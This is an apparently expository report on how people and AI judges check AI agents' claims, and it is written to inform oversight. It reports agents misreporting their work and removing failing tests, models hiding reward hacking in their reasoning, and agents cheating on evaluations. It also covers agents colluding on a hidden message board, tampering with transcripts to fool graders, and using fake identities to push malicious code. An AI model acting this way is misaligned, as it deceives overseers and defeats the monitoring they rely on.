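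Those 339 claims can't show how common false reports are, because the researchers selected cases where a user had objected and the agent had given in. To measure this, they drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Fifty-seven reports had three or more.

Transluce found a far lower rate in the same collection. Its judge identified severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The two studies are compatible because they used very different thresholds. The 37% includes any miscount or unproven explanation, whereas Transluce counted a case as severe only if the misreporting was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. Together, the studies suggest that programmers will find something untrue in many reports and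 something alarming in a few. It is unclear why Transluce's own sessions had so few severe cases, but its staff may set different tasks or supervise their agents more closely.

Complaints from users cover more kinds of work but are weaker evidence of how often failures happen. *Babysitting AI Agents* drew on 163,487 Reddit posts, of which 4,367 described a failure. Besides misreported actions, it found agents that misdescribed the files or systems they were working with (3.2% of failures), the tools they had (3.1%) and the sources they cited (0.8%). Agents sometimes understated their abilities, as when one told its user that it couldn't email anyone, although it had a connection to Gmail. People can complain only about false reports they notice, so the most convincing ones are probably missing.

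AI can help find false claims if it has the records as well as the report. In the study of 339 claims, GPT-6 Astra received each report and the transcript that preceded it. When simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that human annotators had identified. When also given the study's list of typical problems, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. It was sometimes too strict about proof. In one case it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent had not checked the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it.

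### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Overseers can read this reasoning as well as the model's report, and sometimes the two contradict each other. Selena Zhang (2026), on Transluce's site, describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had removed one failing test. In its report to the user, it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick and did not mention the removal.

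The reasoning was better evidence than the report in this case, perhaps because training had put less pressure on the model to polish it. If graders score the reasoning as well, a model may learn to leave damaging admissions out of it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) warned of this and noted that obscured reasoning is difficult to detect. It suggested that developers might have to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, despite the drawbacks of doing so.

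A training run at Google shows the effect. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that its developers didn't intend, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) introduced the company's safety work on a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant passage.

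During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring the run by reading this reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An admission in the model's reasoning was still good evidence of a shortcut, but silence about shortcuts had become much weaker evidence of honest work. If the model never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken, then at the start of training silence would have been about 8.9 times as likely after honest work as after a shortcut. By the end, it would have been only about 2.7 times as likely.

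Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall. This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages.

Baum argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reasoning isn't graded. If a model wrongly concludes that a safety rule doesn't apply, breaks the rule and earns a high score, training reinforces that reasoning. An overseer reading the chain of thought would then find a sincere-looking justification and no admission of wrongdoing. Baum's argument is theoretical, and the Google run doesn't test it.

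Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with more control could more easily leave something out. Vincent Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model available in October 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before the test existed, so nobody knew this at the time.

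## Transcripts and screenshots as evidence for evaluators, 2025 to 2026

OverclaimBench and many other studies of false reports check an agent's account against its transcript, which they treat as true. Whether that is safe depends on who can write to the transcript. The agent writes some of it directly, can influence other parts, and should have no access to the rest.

### Who writes each part

A language model produces only text, so it can't open a web page or pay out money by itself. To refund the kettle, the shop's model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and an order number. Software around the model, called a scaffold, passes the request to the payment system and adds the response to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another message or request, and the loop may run for thousands of steps. In a test, another layer of software hosts the agent's working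 environment, records the steps and handles the grading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the evaluation harness.

| Part of the record | Who or what writes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and messages | The model | The model can write anything, true or false |
| Tool call | The model | The call may do less than the model claims |
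| Tool output | The website, program or computer that responds | It may depend on files or settings the agent can change |
| Recording software | The evaluator or AI developer | It may miss steps, or run where the agent can interfere with it |
| Stored copy | Anyone with write access to the server | Someone may edit or delete entries later |

A transcript is part testimony and part observation. The agent's message "Refund complete" and the payment company's response appear in the same file, but only the response has much warranting value, because the agent didn't write it. Tool output is the hardest part to judge because the agent controls some of its sources and not others. An agent has no control over a payment company's server, but it often has full control over the folder of code it is working on, including the tests.

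For a screenshot, the payment company's server sends the page, the browser draws it, and a program saves the picture. Which program saves it matters a lot, because a harness that captures the screen after every action records awkward moments that an agent choosing its own screenshots could leave out.

The record should also include everything the model read. That can be hard to reconstruct because the tester, the scaffold and the model's developer may each add instructions. Evaluators can overlook parts of it, too. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", a clue that the model was being tested.

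### What a score can hide

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks passed. This became riskier once agents could run code and search the web, because they can pass in ways the tester never intended. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports the results and defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, so that success no longer measures the skill.

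| Test | What some agents did instead | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix a real bug | Looked up a later version of the code, with the bug fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix a real bug | Made the tests pass without a proper fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version): exploit a particular flaw in a server | Crashed the server by overloading it | 4.8% |

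The automatic grader had recorded all of these as successes. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail. The model switched off the check instead, and the tests passed. The record of the passing tests was accurate, but it was no longer evidence that the program worked.

These percentages are minimums, because they count only the cheating that CAISI's search found. They are also shares of all attempts, including failed ones, so the share of successes that came from cheating must be higher. On SWE-bench, the 0.2% corresponds to five of 2,490 attempts (five models on 498 tasks each), all five by o4-mini. Cheating can also distort comparisons between models, because a loophole raises the scores only of those that use it.

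Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, and they receive the same score as honest failures. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to company systems would want to know about these attempts.

Scores can also understate what agents can do. On an airline customer-service test, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how reliably leading agents could succeed five times in a row. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers nine models' attempts at 71 hacking tasks. One agent refused in 10% of attempts, and another set off its provider's safety filter in 30%. A pass rate counts both as failures, although neither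 shows that the agent lacked the skill.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better test design can't replace reading transcripts, because designers can't foresee every loophole and some behaviour leaves no trace in the result. An agent that considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. Better tests do help with known loopholes, since closing one surely takes less work than searching every transcript for its use. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it is taking its coding tests offline and has rewritten unclear rules.

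Published transcripts also let evaluators check one another's methods. CAISI learned from other groups' transcripts that those groups had run SWE-bench without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The test's documentation had not clearly specified whether agents should have access.

### How AI judges read the record

UK AISI's study of hacking tasks produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. Nobody can closely read that much text, and reading a sample is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If 20 out of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating (0.2%, the rate in one row of CAISI's results), someone who reads 100 at random has about an 82% chance of seeing none.

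An AI judge can read all 10,000 transcripts. If 20 of them contain cheating, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, it will flag about 218 transcripts, only 18 of them correctly. These error rates are invented for illustration. A person can check the 218 flags and discard the false ones, but nobody will review the two cases the judge missed.

Keyword searches take fewer resources but easily miss things. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and found only a few because models phrase refusals in many ways.

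CAISI describes its own AI judge in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models each receive the transcript, its original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. For each suspected case, a model gives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages so a person can find them. CAISI reported cases where the three confidence scores averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case of cheating in the results.

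CAISI deliberately began with judges that flagged too much, since people could discard false alarms later. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise that judges looking for rare, serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, should above all avoid misses, because people can easily confirm such an event once it is flagged.

Giving the judges the intended solution made them much more reliable, because without it they mistook unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating. When the three models disagreed, CAISI often found that its rules were unclear. But three judges add little protection if they all make the same mistake, as the signers at Bybit did, and models trained in similar ways may do so.

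For tasks on websites, a judge often receives screenshots along with the agent's actions and its own account of what it is doing. According to *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026), that account can sway AI judges into accepting a failed task as a success, even when the screenshots show that it failed. A shop manager might trust a picture over a written account, but an AI judge may do the reverse. So a company can't assume that the screenshots decided the verdict just because its judge received them.

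### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about how much of the evidence they could not check.

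Their main records were a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average were two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to finish the transcripts.

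For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators suspected that this set was missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that used the message board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

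The investigators used the message board to check whether the larger set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI models look for the agent that wrote each one. The models found the exact action behind 93 messages and the agent that probably wrote six more, but could not trace the last. The investigators concluded that the set covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Even so, the check let them test completeness without taking OpenAI's word.

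Even in this set, some transcripts stopped early, and others lost stretches of activity when the agent's working environment restarted. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated their times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

The fuller data changed what the investigators believed. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of some joint project, but it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They also didn't learn until the third visit that agents had tampered with some of the records. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts had altered entries, and all the alterations the investigators found were small tests.

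An earlier AI search for deception had missed this tampering. Even the later search, which specifically targeted tampering, missed several cases that the investigators found by other means, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader that they assumed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI wasn't using one. Evaluators who do grade transcripts should expect some agents to try to manipulate the transcripts.

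### Relying on AI analysts

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check in full. They did catch some mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

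Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not clearly say that this was deceptive. This bias is harder to correct than a wrong number because it affects which accounts reach the human reader. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

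The investigators believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had that much time, and they thought the work would have been infeasible without AI. They checked what they could by reading selected passages, interviewing nine OpenAI researchers, and comparing some of their estimated times with exact ones from OpenAI. Because they could not check everything, they were less sure of their account than they would be for an incident simple enough to examine by hand.

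### Weighing what they could not rule out

Very successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, so failing to find it proves little by itself. The absence of moderately sophisticated attempts was better evidence. The tests the investigators had seen were crude, far from tampering that could hide itself, and if agents had progressed from one to the other, some intermediate attempts should have turned up. The investigators found none. They also saw no agents announcing such a success on the message board, though they hadn't searched for this thoroughly.

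This argument is sound, because agents on the board usually shared their progress, and a hidden success would probably have left evidence there. But the search for middling cases relied on the same AI analysts that had missed simpler ones, which weakens the argument. It makes extensive hidden tampering unlikely but can't rule out a few isolated cases.

There is similar doubt about the message board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and thought agents had little reason to do so. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, so agents could have changed the record first. Keeping logs where agents couldn't reach them would have removed this doubt.

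OpenAI also supplied nearly all the evidence about its own agents and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators took no fee but used free model access from OpenAI that they valued at about $400,000. They say they noted any important information OpenAI removed. They also admit that some of their decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Their report is strong evidence about the records they saw, but weaker evidence about the period after 13 July, which OpenAI had placed outside the investigation.

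### How long each source may hold

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how reliable such evidence will remain as AI develops. They drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups, and found more than twenty ways current oversight methods could get worse. The table lists the main sources of evidence for oversight, with an example of what might weaken each.

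| Source of evidence | How useful it is now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The most informative source for monitoring | Models that reason in hidden internal states instead of text |
| Actions | A minimum level of oversight, where harmful acts are obvious | Tasks that people find harder to understand |
| Behaviour in tests | Used to look for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Models that recognise a test and behave differently |
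| Memory and messages between systems | Mostly text that people can read | Formats people can't read, or models that keep learning after release |
| Internal activity of the model | Simple detectors are starting to appear in products, but advanced methods are experimental | Changes in how models represent ideas as training continues |
| Training for honesty | Promising but mostly at an early stage | Honesty that doesn't carry over from training to real use |

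These are expert judgements rather than measurements. The researchers call a problem "likely" if they give it a 55% to 75% chance of becoming as severe as they describe before AI fully automates AI research. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning, and whether watching a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm.

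UK AISI thinks that current methods largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, giving a personal view, called present oversight "Not great, not terrible" and wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave. The investigation at OpenAI partly supports this. The transcripts contained plenty of open discussion of cheating, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. But they learned only on their third visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts, so finding obvious misconduct was much easier than ruling out other problems.

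The investigation also depended on the agents reasoning in readable text and writing to one another in abbreviated English. Taylor and colleagues expect both properties to erode. If the agents had exchanged strings of numbers that only models could interpret, the investigators could still have counted the messages but would have struggled to understand them.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that companies keep enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. They also advise keeping the most informative and fragile sources, such as written reasoning, out of training, so that models don't learn to make them look good. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows what can happen otherwise. The sources kept out of training should also be unlikely to fail for the same reason as those used in it. By that standard, a transcript and an AI judge's summary of it are not independent,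 because an altered entry in the transcript could mislead anyone who relied on either.

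## How well people check the work of AI agents: studies of 2025 and 2026

Most people who check an agent's work have a few minutes and whatever the agent's software shows them, whereas the outside investigators at OpenAI had six days and AI models to help them read the agents' transcripts. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave people agents' work that contained known errors and recorded how they checked it. Participants rarely accepted the work without checking anything, but they often checked something that would have looked the same whether the work was right or wrong, and then felt confident in the work.

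A check can fail in three ways. Suppose the kettle refund never went through. A manager might file the agent's report without reading it. Or the manager might look at the wrong evidence, such as the order number in the screenshot, which would be correct whether or not the refund went through. Or the manager might look at the right evidence, the payment company's ledger, but misread "pending" as "paid".

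### Defects that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed all three failures in one experiment. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious defect that made automatic checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a task requirement but passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

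One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to read the code closely, or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

The table shows what happened in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result.

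| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants left 43 defects in the code. They left 28 of these, about two thirds, because they looked at the wrong evidence (the second and third rows), six because they didn't look, and five because they misread the evidence.

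Participants were seldom aware that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of that time presumably went to repairing them.

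More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. About 92% of participants had looked beyond the supplied checks from the start, and that share did not rise, but they chose better tests and read the results better. Practice may explain some of this, but one participant reported checking harder after suspecting "a trap in the questions". Operators at work seldom get such feedback, because unnoticed defects don't appear in any list of results.

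### When the agent's log looks reasonable

Agents that use a web browser usually keep a log of their steps, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a program that lets users watch an agent and interrupt it.

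In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 were wrong. One task asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, as recorded in the log, although the cart was visible in the browser and held two.

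In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's answer was correct, using one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. Several participants explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow one and still misread a price.

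The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that added the specification, highlighted the relevant text and linked each requirement to its evidence. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found that only about a quarter of the steps in a typical web agent's log had any bearing on its answer. Their system, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages behind the answer, then reopens them live with the agent's searches and filters in place. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them with HANSEL and half with a display of source links. Both displays included the full log.

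| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI: ordinary log | 13 of 24 | 233 seconds | 4.2 |
| Magentic-UI: new display | 13 of 24 | 221 seconds | 4.6 |
| Source links and log | 17 of 28 | 168 seconds | 4.8 |
| HANSEL | 19 of 28 | 130 seconds | 6.1 |

The times for the HANSEL experiment cover only the tasks that participants got right, and participants also had to correct the errors they found. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

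Both new displays saved time, but neither clearly helped people catch more errors. Both made people more confident, including when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 with the ordinary log and 4.8 with the new display. With the ordinary log, participants accepted 22 of 24 right answers and 11 of 24 wrong ones, so they were only twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. With the new display, they were about 2.2 times as likely.

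HANSEL is faster, but people who use it may miss relevant pages. In half of the successful checks with HANSEL, people never left its window, compared with 2 of 42 with the source links. That is efficient if HANSEL has picked the right pages, but it found only 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and someone who stays inside the window probably won't see the rest.

People may check agents' work less well in ordinary use than in these experiments, where half of the answers in the table were wrong and participants knew their job was to judge them. Current agents are better than the ones in the Magentic-UI studies, so their errors should be rarer, but people may then stop expecting errors and check less carefully.

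### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

An overseer who watches an agent work could in theory notice problems that logs don't record. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with web pages that used "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause, let run or skip to register disagreement. The researchers didn't mention dark patterns beforehand.

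Supervised agents avoided 10 of the 16 patterns more often than people working alone did, four equally often and two less often. The study's text counts 14 improvements, which matches its table only if the four ties are included. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for harmful default settings but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that forced users to register. Each comparison had roughly 11 people, so the smaller differences mean little.

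Yet when people supervised an agent, they reported not noticing a manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Some of the improvement may also be due to the agent, since Tang and colleagues chose the one that had best avoided dark patterns in an earlier test.

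Supervisors tended to look only where the agent went. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices, which distracted them from the page. Although they were watching a full recording, the agent was in effect choosing their evidence, much as it does when it selects a screenshot.

### Whether reviewers grow less careful

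Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens after months of reviewing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to follow 400 people who reviewed AI agents' pull requests over about seven months of 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, and the study covered 11,429 reviews in all.

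Reviewers became more approving over time. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

In January, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, they approved agents' requests about 10 percentage points more often than people's, so greater leniency toward all pull requests doesn't seem to explain the trend. The size of agents' changes stayed about the same, so the later ones don't seem to have been simpler.

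Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good. They may have had too much to review, which would fit the rise in the typical wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have stopped inspecting closely out of habit, as people do with browser warnings that are nearly always false alarms. The researchers favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

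The data show that reviewers approved more changes as they had more exposure to agents, but not that they became less careful. A reviewer who approves a change has less to complain about, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The study did not measure the quality of the code, so we can't tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

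Interviews make it plausible that people become somewhat less careful. For *WAYPOINT*, a study that cites the GitHub findings, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked ten software practitioners how they review the plans that coding agents write before starting work. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

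Some of this skimming is a sensible use of time. One practitioner spent under five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Skimming a plan does little harm if someone checks the work later, but it does more if every later reviewer assumes that an earlier one checked it.

Felder and colleagues also built a tool that turns a plan into a structured document listing the agent's assumptions and the tests its work must pass. In a trial, 16 developers more often questioned what the software should do and how to verify it when they used the tool than when they used ordinary plans. They felt more in control, but reviewing took longer. Better checking may take more time, in which case displays designed to save time don't address how well people check.

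### Pointing people to the choices that matter

People often look at the wrong evidence, so software might help by pointing them to the right evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this. The model monitors an agent by reading its work, picking out the consequential choices that the user should confirm, and citing the evidence for each. For example, an agent running an experiment might drop incomplete records, which could be reasonable but changes whom the results describe.

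The researchers built three tests, each with 100 examples from software engineering. In the first, they deleted requirements from a task's instructions, and the monitor had to find what the code did in the cases those requirements had covered. In the second, they changed five behaviours in a program so that it departed from its instructions but still passed its existing tests, like the silent defects in the Python tasks. In the third, they cut off real conversations with coding agents just before the user objected to a choice, and the monitor had to identify that choice.

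They also developed a way to organise the record before the monitor reads it. Fixed rules, with no AI model involved, group the record into small units of what the user asked, what the agent did and what came back. The rules then connect related units and link each unit to the original text. The monitor reads this map instead of one long transcript.

With the map, all eight models got better at finding evidence in the real conversations, by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the best cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of conversations. Monitors did worse on longer records, where people most need help.

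The researchers built the third test from users' objections, so it also can't include choices that users failed to notice. A monitor would be most useful for those choices.

Sun and colleagues tried the method on five research tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed because they reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only with the added review. The five tasks are worked examples, not an experiment, and none of the tests measured whether people make better decisions with a monitor. People might also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, as some readers of Internet Explorer's help file did with phishing warnings, but the monitor misses four cases in ten, too many to justify that trust.

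### What trust in the medium explains

None of these experiments presented the same evidence in two media, so they cannot measure how much trust in the medium contributed to the failures. The closest evidence comes from the two new web displays, where highlighted pages and ticked requirements raised people's confidence without clearly helping them catch errors. This suggests that people were responding partly to the form of the evidence.

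Trust in the medium probably does the most harm by leading people to accept the wrong kind of evidence. One participant in the Python experiment assumed that the code was correct because the tests passed, although the instructions had warned that passing proved little. Another, in the Magentic-UI studies, accepted a wrong answer because the relevant information was on the screen. Both treated a type of evidence as reliable without asking whether they would have seen the same evidence if the agent had failed.

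Lack of skill contributes to the same failure. A programmer who distrusts a passing test still has to think of entering a charge with an equal refund. Advanced programmers fixed about three times the share of silent defects that beginners did, and nothing suggests they did so because they trusted test results less. Telling people to be more suspicious would therefore help only those who know what else to check.

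Failing to look at an agent's work seems to have more to do with workload and low stakes. It was rare in the Python experiment, where people had one task at a time and a researcher was recording them. The practitioners who skimmed plans said they had limited time and could undo mistakes later. One participant in the Python experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. A busy person may still use a passing test or a tidy log as an excuse to stop checking.

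Participants in the Python experiment produced revealing evidence in 35 tasks and usually understood it, doing so in 30. This is encouraging for tools that show people the right evidence, but those participants had mostly designed their own tests and knew what they were looking for. Someone who is shown a page chosen by software may not know what to look for.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code past a human reviewer who didn't know an AI test was under way. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI was testing seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

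In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities and used these to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

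People have good reason to trust support from several independent people, which normally has high warranting value. But the agent had invented these people, so their apparent agreement was no stronger evidence than the agent's own claim.

The maintainer's refusal shows that a human reviewer can stop a capable agent that is actively trying to deceive them. One case can't establish how often reviewers would succeed, and attempts that fool the reviewer are less likely to come to light. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Its report doesn't explain what made the maintainer suspicious, so it is unclear whether reading the code, doubting the identities or general caution was decisive.

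The refusal didn't alert the institute either. Its security team noticed unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and found the malicious submission while investigating. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing the agents as "going rogue", because people had asked them to hack and given them the means. The institute is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

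The maintainer's position also differed from that of most people who oversee agents. Open-source maintainers expect some strangers to submit bad code, and they lose little by refusing a stranger's change. A shop manager has chosen the agent, has probably seen it succeed many times, and has to redo any work they reject.

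## Proving where a record came from: signatures, labels and protected logs, 2021 to 2026

A reviewer usually can't tell by looking at a screenshot or log whether it has been altered. Software can detect a change if the program that made the record also signed it. An industry group has been developing signatures for photographs and video since 2021, and researchers now propose similar protection for the records of AI agents. The mathematics behind these signatures is reliable, but a signature shows only that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, so a record that was false from the start can still have a valid signature.

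### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so people can use the hash to identify the file.

A hash alone doesn't protect a file. If the shop's agent saved a screenshot next to its hash, the agent could later swap the picture and save a new hash. The manager would notice only by comparing the new hash with a copy of the old one kept somewhere else.

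A digital signature solves this problem with two linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A forger without the private key can change the file but can't make a valid signature for the new version. A certificate, like the one behind a browser's padlock, links the public key to a name.

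### How Content Credentials work

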